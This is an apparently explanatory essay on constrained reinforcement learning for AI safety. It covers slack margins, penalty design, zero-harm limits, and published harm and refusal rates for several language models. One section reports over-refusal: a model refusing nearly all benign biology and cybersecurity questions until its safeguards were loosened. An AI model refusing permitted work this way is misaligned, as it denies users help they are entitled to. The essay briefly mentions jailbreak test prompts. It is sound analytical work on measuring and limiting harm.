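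In experiments, the method worked well on a benchmark about fictional authors. It raised the forgetting score of a three-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model from 0.08 to 0.91 and its general usefulness score from 0.66 to 0.68. It did worse on news articles, where the retained-knowledge score of a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model fell from 0.56 to 0.40. A model retrained without the articles scored 0.56. Either the retention loss exceeded its limit, or limiting that loss didn't protect this kind of knowledge. Entesari and colleagues did not test whether attackers can recover the forgotten material.

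A developer could use the same device for harm and refusals by capping each at 10 per cent above the current model's rate. The current model would then satisfy both limits with slack, if neither rate is zero. But these limits allow a model to become slightly worse on both. If the developer instead requires less harm than the current model causes, they can no longer use that model to show that slack exists.

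### What published rates reveal

Published tests roughly indicate the joint margin when they report both harmful answers and wrongful refusals for the same model. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports both for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model responded harmlessly to 99.78 per cent of harmful requests and refused 0.23 per cent of benign ones. With limits of 1 per cent on harm and 5 per cent on refusals, its slack is 0.78 and 4.77 points respectively. Since no policy can have a negative harm rate, ζ lies between 0.78 and 1 point on those test prompts, ignoring sampling error. That is about four times the margin in the worked example, so the optimistic view is right for these prompts and limits.

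An older model shows why such rates bound ζ only from below. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76 per cent, so it answers 1.24 per cent of harmful requests harmfully and misses the 1 per cent limit. Yet the later model met that limit with little apparent cost in refusals, since the review gives Opus 4.1 a benign refusal rate of 0.13 per cent. (The two figures for Opus 4.1 come from different publications, so the prompts may differ.)

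The published rates are much less informative under stricter limits. If both limits were 0.1 per cent, Opus 4.5 would exceed both, and its results would not show whether some other policy could meet them. The review also calls the test of harmful requests saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. Harder prompts could give a higher harm rate. Grading errors also matter at this scale. If a grader wrongly marks one harmless response in 200 as harmful, the measured harm rate rises by about half a percentage point, which is more than the margin in the worked example.

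Measured rates of wrongful refusal can depend heavily on the choice of benign prompts. For its 2026 models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports very low rates on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Outside testers using other prompts found much higher refusal rates. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35 per cent.

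These results are compatible. Suppose 2 per cent of all benign requests concern biology or cybersecurity, and the model refuses all of these and 0.2 per cent of the rest. Its overall refusal rate is about 2.2 per cent, which meets a 5 per cent limit on the average, but it fails almost every biologist. If biology had its own 5 per cent limit, the model's slack on that limit would be about −95 points, the same as for a model that refuses every request.

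The rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores, one that included these fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A fallback model is a more useful void action than silence because the user may still get help. If the developer counts fallback answers as help, the margin on refusals grows, but any harmful answers from the older model must then count towards the harm limit.

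Developers can also change a refusal rate by adjusting the safeguards around a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If the refusal rate on biology questions started near 100 per cent and fell by the same proportion, it would now be about 15 per cent, three times the limit in the example. The earlier rate evidently reflected a cautious setting, so it was a poor guide to the lowest rate the model could achieve.

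Lowering refusals adds to the joint margin only if harm stays within its limit, and reducing one can increase the other. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor on cybersecurity tests in a coding tool, but also refused more benign ones. By contrast, Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as having high rates of harmless responses and one of the lowest wrongful refusal rates of any recent model. To estimate ζ from such results, a developer would need to measure both rates at several safeguard settings, on the same mix of requests that users send.

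## Limits set at zero harm

A model that refuses every request has slack under any positive limit on harmful answers, and the slack equals the limit. As the limit falls towards zero, so does the margin. Let D(π) be the average harm a policy π causes, so that its safety value is S(π) = −D(π), and set the limit at b = 0. If harm cannot be negative, S(π) never rises above zero, and

ζ = (largest possible S(π)) − 0 ≤ 0.

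No policy can cause less than zero harm, so no policy is strictly feasible under a zero-harm limit, and Slater's condition fails. Because the slack ζ is zero, the usual multiplier cap, which is the reward range divided by ζ, is not finite, and neither is a sample bound that contains 1/ζ². Theorems with such terms don't apply to a zero-harm limit, even when a policy that meets it is known.

### How the scoring of harm creates room

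Safe RLHF can also use a limit of zero, but its cost model scores safe responses below zero and unsafe ones above it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on this scale. The safest reached an average cost of −13.85, so a limit of zero leaves a margin of at least 13.85 points. If the same responses instead score 1 when unsafe and 0 when safe, a limit of zero leaves no margin.

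The cost model that Pandit and colleagues built for Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF) gives every response a score strictly between 0 and 1. No policy could therefore meet a limit of zero, even with no slack, so the designer has to choose a positive limit.

Scores below zero create slack by letting very safe responses offset unsafe ones. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a model's answer to one prompt has a harm score of −10 and its answer to another has a score of 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies the limit, but the second answer is still unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". This slack meets the theorems' assumption, but it doesn't protect the person who receives the second answer.

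The scoring can change during training, for instance when an outer problem refits the cost model, as in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*. If one version of the score puts no response on the safe side of the limit, no margin holds for every version, and the multiplier cap no longer applies to any of them.

### When a large fixed price is enough

A designer without a usable cap can still choose a price λ and charge it for every unit of harm. Suppose a risky action earns g more than the best harmless action and causes harm with probability h. At price λ its advantage is g − λh, so training avoids it when

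λ > g/h.

| Extra reward | Probability of harm | Price must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 |

With finitely many actions, one of these ratios of gain to harm is the largest, and any penalty per unit of harm above it produces zero harm. The same holds for finite CMDPs, which have finitely many deterministic policies. With a continuous range of actions, there may be no largest ratio. In the earlier x² example, a gain of x causes harm of x², so the ratio is 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero.

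A designer who sets the penalty in advance has to know the smallest positive risk that any action carries. If rewards span a range of 1 and every action is either harmless or has a risk of at least h, a penalty above 1/h is enough. The smallest risk replaces ζ in the denominator, and it is at least as hard to determine.

Very large penalties also slow learning. With a penalty of 1.1 million per harm, an action with a one-in-a-million risk has an average return of −0.1, but almost every trial returns +1. The standard deviation is about 1,100, so reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 480 million trials. After 100,000 trials, there is a 90 per cent chance that no harm has occurred, in which case the learner's estimate of the action's value is still +1. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalty coefficients can make gradients noisier and policies overly conservative.

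The shape of the penalty also matters. According to *CSPO*, smooth penalties, such as the square of the violation, typically become exact only as the coefficient goes to infinity. For example, the action in the first row earns 10 units of reward per unit of harm. If the penalty is ρ times the square of the average harm D, training maximises 10D − ρD² and settles at D = 5/ρ, which is small for a large ρ but never zero.

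A bonus for randomness has a similar effect. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies systems that earn such a bonus, and proves that a large enough penalty makes the best policy safe to within any tolerance above zero. The drift penalty in language-model training works the same way. In the earlier example with one safe and one unsafe response, a multiplier of about 2.4 lowers the unsafe share to one in a million, but no finite multiplier removes it. (The price is so low there because the unsafe response does harm every time.)

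### The fixed penalty in Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit and colleagues replace Safe RLHF's moving multiplier with a fixed penalty on the excess over a cost limit d. Training maximises

R(π) − λ max(D(π) − d, 0),

where D(π) is now the average cost. The penalty stops at the limit, so extra safety earns nothing. In the roomy two-policy example, any λ above 2.5 makes the half-and-half mixture the single best policy, so training has no reason to switch between the two policies as multiplier methods do. Pandit and colleagues stress this advantage, because nobody can sensibly average the weights of large networks from different rounds. At a limit of zero, however, max(D(π), 0) is just D(π) when harm cannot be negative, and the method becomes an ordinary fixed price.

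Their theorem concerns a policy π̂ that maximises this objective. It earns at least as much reward as the best allowed policy π*, and exceeds the limit by at most ε, provided that

λ ≥ R_max/ε,

where R_max bounds the size of the reward. As with a multiplier stuck at its cap, the excess is at most the reward range divided by the price. If rewards can be negative, the range is up to 2R_max, and the theorem needs λ ≥ 2R_max/ε. The argument requires a policy that meets the limit, but no slack.

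A designer who accepts an excess of ε doesn't need to know ζ, but one who wants no excess does. They could tighten the limit by ε to absorb the excess, but some policy must then meet the tightened limit, so ζ must be at least ε. Or they could choose λ large enough to remove the excess entirely. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a penalty of this shape has the same solutions as the constrained problem if its coefficient is at least the largest optimal multiplier. (It should be strictly larger, because at equality some policies that break the limit can tie with the best allowed one.) Before training, the general bound on that multiplier again divides by ζ, so using it to choose λ for an exact guarantee also requires knowing the margin.

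In practice, researchers choose the penalty coefficient by trial and error. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses 5 because it worked across tasks, and states that the largest multiplier is intractable to estimate. Pandit and colleagues use a "fixed moderate" λ, chosen after testing several values, and their algorithm does not use R_max. If rewards ranged over 20 points, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 would require λ = 2,000. With λ = 10, the theorem would allow an excess of 2, even though the maximum cost is 1.

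The experiments are still encouraging. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, CS-RLHF gave 14 unsafe responses and Safe RLHF gave 98. However, the responses were classified by the cost model that had guided CS-RLHF's training, and this favours CS-RLHF. Human judges compared the two models on 1,172 prompts and also preferred CS-RLHF on harmlessness, but by a much smaller margin, with a win rate of 59 per cent. CS-RLHF changed the cost model as well as the penalty, so the comparison does not show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

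In another test, the cost model passed 898 of CS-RLHF's responses to 1,000 random prompts as safe, but human experts judged 56 of those unsafe. A policy could therefore satisfy a very strict limit on the cost score and still give harmful answers that the model rates as safe.

### Limits that apply to every prompt

CS-RLHF's limit is an average, like nearly all the limits so far. A designer who wants to rule out compensation between prompts can impose the limit on each prompt separately. If a policy can choose its response to each prompt freely, the margin is then

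ζ = smallest value, over all prompts, of (safety value of the safest response − b).

Suppose the safest response clears the limit by 10 points on 999 prompts and by 0.01 on the last one. The margin is about 9.99 if the limit applies to the average, but only 0.01 if it applies to every prompt. With a limit on every prompt, a single prompt with no safe response makes the problem infeasible.

Peng and colleagues go further and require every response the model might give to have a cost of at most zero. They write this as a limit of zero on the average of max(cost, 0). Unlike Safe RLHF's scores, this average can't fall below zero, so no policy has slack. Without slack, strong duality may fail, and Peng and colleagues give this as a reason for abandoning the usual multiplier method.

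Rectified policy optimisation (RePO) raises a penalty λ in proportion to the positive costs in each batch and never lowers it. Safe responses train the model only to be more helpful. For unsafe responses, the objective is reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ. This division keeps the updates at a manageable size, but the weight on cost then never exceeds 1 (apart from fixed scale factors), however large λ becomes, while the weight on reward for safe responses stays at 1. The algorithm therefore can't give cost the unlimited weight that zero harm may require. A language model also normally gives every possible response some probability, so training alone can't completely exclude the unsafe ones.

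RePO still did much better than the method that limits average cost. Both methods in the table used the same cost model for training, and all costs are for a limit of zero.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | before safety training | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |
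| Alpaca, 7 billion weights | before safety training | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost almost 7 points below the limit, yet nearly a quarter of its responses are unsafe by the same scores. In a further experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average limit made it no safer, because the limit, already met, no longer affected training. RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. Neither method came close to making every response safe, especially in the GPT-4 evaluation, which used a different mix of prompts.

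In tests on small language models, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) found in *Every Sample Counts* that tightening an average limit left large violations in place, as did raising a fixed penalty. Both approaches weight every example's constraint equally, so easy examples end up far inside the limit while hard ones still break it. Their method instead gives each training example its own multiplier, which grows only where that example's limit is hard to meet, and adds a quadratic term to cope with the non-convexity of networks. In a task of ranking search results, the worst 5 per cent of test examples had a mean constraint loss of 120 with an average limit, 105 with a fixed penalty and 2.4 with individual limits.

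For their safety test, Hounie and colleagues set a minimum probability of refusal on every harmful training prompt and a maximum on every benign one. The resulting model refused all the harmful prompts in a held-out test, and its helpfulness score fell by 5 per cent. Other methods lost 9 per cent at the same refusal rate. On a second set of prompts, a cost model rated only 96 per cent of the trained model's responses harmless. Enforcing a limit on every training example does not guarantee that the limit holds for new prompts, and Hounie and colleagues prove no bound for them.

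### What a clean test can establish

A perfect test result doesn't establish zero harm either. If each trial causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Trials, all without harm | Upper bound on the harm rate |
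|---|---|
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

So even if CS-RLHF had answered all 120 jailbreak prompts safely, its harm rate on such prompts could still be as high as 2.5 per cent. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a harmful response, and no number of trials can show that the rate is zero.

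A system's true rate of harm also has to be well below the target for the system to be likely to pass. If the true rate is one in two million, the system has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3 million trials without harm. At one in ten million, the chance is 74 per cent. A single harmful result raises the number of trials needed from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

Setting a separate limit for each type of prompt requires many more trials. A type that makes up one in a thousand requests supplies only 3,000 of three million trials, so even if none of them shows harm, the developer can only bound that type's harm rate at 0.1 per cent. Bounding the rate at one in a million for each of 1,000 types takes about three billion trials. The 3/n rule holds only if the grader catches every harm and future requests resemble those tested. Attackers violate the second condition because they search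 for prompts that cause harm.

The same floor affects the choice of a fixed penalty for harm. After three million trials of an action without harm, its risk of harm may still be just below one in a million. If the action earns 1 extra unit of reward, the penalty needed to rule it out may then be above a million units.

### Loosening the limit

The usual fix is to lower the required safety level slightly. In *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) remark that lowering achievable limits by φ gives the problem a margin of φ, which yields the usual bound on the multipliers, in this case 1/φ.

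The mathematics is correct, but the guarantee now covers a weaker limit, which allows a harm rate of φ where the original allowed none. Tolerating some violation likewise removed ζ from the formula in the sampling bounds. A reward-maximising policy will usually cause as much harm as the new limit permits, which at φ = 0.001 is up to 1,000 harmful outcomes in a million runs. Lowering φ to 0.000001 raises the multiplier cap to a million, the same value that a one-in-a-million risk required before.

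When the limit is zero harm, it can be better to keep it at zero and use the cap as a fixed penalty on harm than to loosen the limit. If an action earns 1 extra unit of reward and does harm one time in ten, the best policy under a loosened limit of 0.001 uses it in 1 per cent of runs, which exhausts the allowance. A fixed penalty of 1/0.001 = 1,000 per unit of harm is far above the 10 needed to rule the action out, so the best policy never uses it. The worst-case harm rate is 0.001 with either method, but under the fixed penalty the rate can reach 0.001 only if some action earns at least 1,000 units of reward per unit of harm.

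The designer also has to decide how much to loosen. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, let training make that choice. The designer specifies a cost h(u) for loosening the limit by u, and training maximises

R(π) − h(u) subject to S(π) ≥ b − u.

Training loosens the limit until the penalty for the next small step equals the reward it would gain. At that point, the marginal penalty equals the optimal multiplier at the loosened limit. Training loosens a difficult limit more than an easy one, which it hardly changes. If the original limit is impossible to meet, training finds one that can be met. Slater's condition has to hold only for some amount of loosening u, and when scores are bounded, a large enough u always satisfies it.

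Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to CMDPs. In one experiment, a robot had to spend minimum amounts of time in two areas and as much time as possible in a third, but it could not meet both minimums. An ordinary constrained method produced a policy that ignored the third area, while the resilient method lowered the minimums and covered all three. They prove that the average violation shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds. However, they measure violation against the loosened limits, so it can be near zero even when the policy breaks the original limits by a wide margin. Anyone who relies on the guarantee therefore also needs to know the final u.

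When a limit is set at zero harm, whether any harm remains depends on the form of h. With a quadratic cost h(u) = αu², the first small step of loosening adds almost nothing to the cost, so training always loosens a limit whose multiplier is positive. For the action with 10 units of reward per unit of harm, the loosening stops where 2αu = 10. At α = 1,000 this gives u = 0.005, and the policy uses the action in 5 per cent of runs. With a linear cost γu, every equal step adds the same amount, and the limit stays at zero for any γ above 10. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon point out that a linear cost is equivalent to a fixed penalty.

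*Every Sample Counts* relaxes each example's limit, with a quadratic penalty on the relaxation, and measures the effect on safety. Strict individual limits made 96 per cent of responses harmless. On the same prompts, the relaxed version reached 77 per cent with a penalty weight of 20 and 60 per cent with a weight of 10. But the relaxed models stayed closer to the helpful but unsafe reference model, with average divergences of 0.12 and 0.087 respectively, compared with 0.2 under the strict limits.

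## Guarantees that do not assume slack

Theorems whose bounds divide by the margin ζ do not cover a limit of zero harm, because no policy has slack under that limit. Some algorithms still have a guarantee in this case. They may violate the limit while they learn, but their total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average violation per round shrinks towards zero.

### A fallback for any margin

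*Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm for two kinds of environment: those where safety signals vary at random around fixed averages, and those where they can change arbitrarily from episode to episode. The algorithm does not need to be told which kind it is in. A 2024 algorithm could already do this, but after each episode it needed the reward and safety signal of every action it might have taken. The newer one needs only those of the actions it took.

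The algorithm adjusts one multiplier per limit and does not take ζ as an input. If there is enough slack, the multipliers stay bounded by themselves, as in the bandit methods described earlier. With m limits and H steps per episode, their sum never exceeds 112mH²/ζ², with high probability. For cases with too little slack, the algorithm also caps each multiplier at T^(1/4). The stronger guarantee applies once the bound is no higher than the cap:

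112mH²/ζ² ≤ T^(1/4), which is the same as ζ ≥ T^(−1/8) · H · √(112m).

Under stable conditions, regret and net violation are then at most about √T times the bound on the multipliers, up to logarithmic factors.

Because of the eighth root, only very long runs satisfy this condition. With one limit and the largest possible margin, ζ = H, it requires 112⁴ episodes, or about 157 million. With a tenth of that margin, it requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At one episode per second, the first run would take five years and the second 500 million years.

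When the condition fails, even with ζ = 0, the multipliers can rise to the cap. Regret and net violation are then of order T^(1/4) × √T = T^(3/4). For most runs of realistic length, this is the only guarantee. But the factor of 112 comes from the proof, so the multipliers may well settle much earlier in practice.

### Keeping every policy that might be safe

Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, lower the fallback from T^(3/4) to √T by giving up multipliers altogether. Their algorithm, WC-OPS, repeats four steps:

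1. Estimate the transition probabilities and safety signals from earlier episodes.
2. Raise every safety estimate by a bonus that shrinks as 1/√n, where n counts how often the learner has taken that action in that state.
3. Keep all policies that meet the limits according to the raised estimates, allowing for any transition probabilities consistent with the data.
4. Within this set, move the current policy towards higher reward.

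OptPess-LP, the zero-violation method described earlier, lowers its safety estimates instead, so without slack no policy would pass its test. When the estimates are raised, every policy that meets the limits passes, with high probability. If the limits are achievable, the passing policies therefore include the best allowed policy, π*. This is enough for regret of order √T, even if the margin is zero.

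The set can also contain unsafe policies, but their true shortfall is at most about twice the bonus, plus a term for errors in the transition probabilities. These errors shrink with more data, and their sum over T episodes grows only as √T. The argument limits the shortfall in each episode separately, so it bounds the positive violation.

In the earlier example without slack (safety values of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, with the limit at 0.8), an estimate of 0.799 for A drove the multiplier to its cap. If WC-OPS has the same estimate and adds a bonus of 0.01 to both policies, the raised values are 0.809 and 0.61. The learner may then use B up to 4.5 per cent of the time, which would put its true safety value at most 0.009 below the limit. With a hundred times as much data, the bonus falls to 0.001. If the estimates are then correct, B's share is at most 0.5 per cent and the shortfall is at most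 0.001.

The shortfall never has to reach zero. If B earns more than A, the learner uses as much of B as the bonus allows, so it approaches the limit while still violating it.

Efroni and colleagues had already proved these rates under stable conditions for their linear-programming methods, assuming only that some policy meets the limits. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues extended this result to rewards that change arbitrarily. WC-OPS adds a guarantee for limits that also change arbitrarily.

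WC-OPS is also slower because it has to solve an optimisation problem over all states and actions in every episode, whereas the multiplier method by Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues updates the policy one state at a time.

### What remains when limits change arbitrarily

WC-OPS keeps a running total of the violations it has observed. Under stable conditions, the total after t episodes stays below a threshold of order √t with high probability. While it does, each safety estimate is a plain average of past observations. If the total passes the threshold, the algorithm gives recent observations more weight so that the set of allowed policies adapts to the changing conditions.

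This keeps the net violation at order √T even without slack, but some policy still has to meet the limits. If every policy broke them in every episode, no algorithm could succeed. The proof implicitly assumes that some policy meets the limits in every episode, at every step it might take. (As printed, the rule can also give an observation a weight above 1 when the learner has rarely taken an action, and the proof for changing limits does not allow for this. Capping the weight at 1 would probably repair it.)

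The guarantee on reward still depends on slack. WC-OPS earns at least a share ζ/(1 + ζ) of the reward of the best policy without limits, minus a loss of order √T. Here ζ is the smallest slack at any step, in any episode and on any limit. Suppose the safest policy takes ten steps, with slack of 0.5 at nine of them and none at the tenth. Its total slack is 4.5, but ζ is 0, so the guaranteed share is also 0. The theorem still limits violations, but a policy that earns nothing would satisfy its guarantee on reward.

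### Tests in small simulated problems

Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues ran each test about ten times. With stable rewards and limits, WC-OPS had about as much regret as Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming method and less than their multiplier method. In one experiment it had clearly lower violation than both, and in another all three had similar violation. When rewards changed arbitrarily, WC-OPS had less regret than the linear-programming method, with similar violation.

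For limits that change arbitrarily, WC-OPS was compared only with a greedy method that treats its current averages as correct and has no guarantee. WC-OPS earned more reward, and violation was again similar. The experiments support the claim that an algorithm without multipliers can perform well on small problems. They do not test the improvement from T^(3/4) to √T, because they do not include the earlier best-of-both-worlds algorithms.

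### Replacing the pull of slack

A multiplier method can also work without slack if something else keeps the multiplier from growing. Yu, Lee and Lee show this for online convex optimisation, a simpler setting without states. In each round the learner picks a point, such as a division of an advertising budget, and then sees a loss and a shortfall, both convex functions of the point. Losses may change arbitrarily, but the limits vary around a fixed average.

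The algorithm keeps a number Q that tracks past violations, and the penalty for a violation grows exponentially with Q. In a standard method, a large penalty pushes the learner towards its safest choice, whose slack then lowers Q by about ζ per round. An earlier method that relies on this decrease has a violation bound of order √T/ζ. When ζ = 0, the safest choice keeps Q level on average instead of lowering it.

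Yu and colleagues supply the missing pull by subtracting a small amount Rₜ, called a regulariser, in every round:

new Q = old Q + shortfall − Rₜ.

Lowering Q does not undo any violation. Since Q starts at zero, the total violation equals the final Q plus the sum of all the Rₜ. If Rₜ is too small, Q can grow out of control, and if Rₜ is too large, the algorithm removes too much real violation from Q.

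The right size follows from the error it has to cancel. Let λₜ be the price in round t. Learning with changing prices adds an error of order √(λ₁² + … + λ_T²) to the bound on regret. Apart from constants and a small extra term, the regulariser is

Rₜ = [ √(λ₁² + … + λₜ²) − √(λ₁² + … + λₜ₋₁²) ] / λₜ.

In the proof, multiplying each Rₜ by λₜ and summing the products cancels all the intermediate terms, leaving exactly the error. If λₜ were constant, Rₜ would be √t − √(t−1), or about 1/(2√t). That is 0.005 in round 10,000 and 0.0005 in round one million, and the sum of Rₜ over a million rounds is 1,000.

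With this choice, regret is of order √T and net violation is of order √T log T, both on average and with high probability. The logarithm appears because the proof bounds an exponential function of Q, then takes a logarithm to bound Q itself. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so at a million rounds, ignoring constants, the new violation bound is smaller than √T/ζ when ζ is below about 0.07.

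A variant of the algorithm bounds the positive violation at the same order, but its regret bound uses a weaker benchmark, the best choice that meets the limit in every round. Suppose a choice has slack 0.2 in nine rounds out of ten and misses the limit by 1 in the tenth. Its average slack is 0.08, so it is allowed in the main theorem's benchmark but not in the variant's. If all high-reward choices are like this, the variant may have low regret and still earn very little reward.

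Both versions require convex losses and limits, so the theorems do not cover training the weights of a neural network.

### Average violation after a million rounds

The table converts the bounds into per-round averages. It omits all constants, and all logarithms except the one in the bound by Yu, Lee and Lee.

| Method | Total violation | Average at 1 million rounds | Average at 100 million rounds |
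|---|---|---|---|
| Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, fallback | T^(3/4), net | 0.032 | 0.01 |
| Yu, Lee and Lee | √T log T, net | 0.014 | 0.0018 |
| Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, stable conditions | √T, positive | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The constants greatly affect the bound. For WC-OPS with one state, two actions, one limit and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the full formula bounds the average violation at no better than 0.17 per episode after a million episodes, compared with 0.001 in the table. Lowering the proven bound to 0.001 would take more than 40 billion episodes. The experiments suggest that real violations are lower, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

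### Why the lower bound for zero violation still holds

These results are consistent with the proof by Vaswani and colleagues that zero violation needs data in proportion to 1/ζ², because the methods have a weaker guarantee. Their total violation can keep growing for as long as they run, even though the average shrinks.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues proved a lower bound of order √T/ζ on regret, but only for algorithms whose total violation grows more slowly than √T. The bound therefore does not rule out the result for WC-OPS either.

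*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* gives the number of episodes needed by a learner that gathers its own data. With S states and A actions, finding a policy that may violate the constraint by up to ε takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. Finding one that may not violate it at all takes on the order of SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²), which is larger by a factor of H²/ζ².

Training against a stricter limit can turn a small average violation into zero, but only if the margin ζ is positive, because with ζ = 0 any increase in the limit makes the problem impossible. If the average violation after T rounds is 1/√T, the limit has to rise by at least that much. It can't rise by more than ζ, or no policy could meet it, so T must be at least 1/ζ². For ζ = 0.001, that is a million rounds, and limiting the loss of reward takes even more, as it does with a simulator.

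A learner that must never break a limit during training can have much higher regret when slack is small. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* improves on the methods that start from a known safe policy with slack ζ₀. Its learner first looks for a policy with more slack, without ever breaking a limit, and then uses that policy as its base. The regret is of order √T/ζ + 1/(ζ₀ζ), and a matching lower bound shows that no safe algorithm can do better, apart from logarithms and factors such as the number of states. With ζ = 0.001 and a million episodes, the first term alone is a million, as large as the number of episodes, so the bound guarantees nothing. WC-OPS would have regret of order 1,000 in the same problem because it is allowed to break the limit.

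### Where a shrinking average is acceptable

A shrinking average violation is enough when the damage is roughly proportional to the total excess and nobody is seriously hurt during training. For example, a data centre may have a target for average power use, where each unit above the target costs about the same whenever it occurs. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) lists exploration-heavy tasks and loosely constrained resource allocation as cases where some risk is acceptable in return for faster learning. If later savings make up for earlier excess, as with an annual energy budget, even a bound on net violation is enough.

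It is also acceptable when training happens in a simulator or on scoring software, where violations harm nobody. The finished policy may still fall slightly short of the limit, so before releasing it the developer has to decide whether that shortfall is tolerable.

The guarantees are unsuitable when a single violation can do serious or permanent harm. A total violation of 1,000 over a million rounds could mean a shortfall of 0.001 in every round, or a shortfall of 1 in each of 1,000 rounds. These may be equally acceptable for a power budget, but not for a system that sets drug doses. *Distributed Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2023) also notes that violations can still occur in many rounds when the total grows slowly.

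Early users would bear most of the risk, because under a √T bound the first 1 per cent of a run can contain 10 per cent of the violation allowed over the whole run. A developer can move this phase into a simulator only if the simulator is accurate enough for what the model learns there to apply in real use.

Under a limit of zero harm, the total violation equals the total harm. If each harmful outcome counts as 1, a √T bound allows an expected 1,000 harmful outcomes in a million runs and 10,000 in 100 million, again ignoring constants. Ten times as many people can be harmed even though the harm rate falls tenfold.
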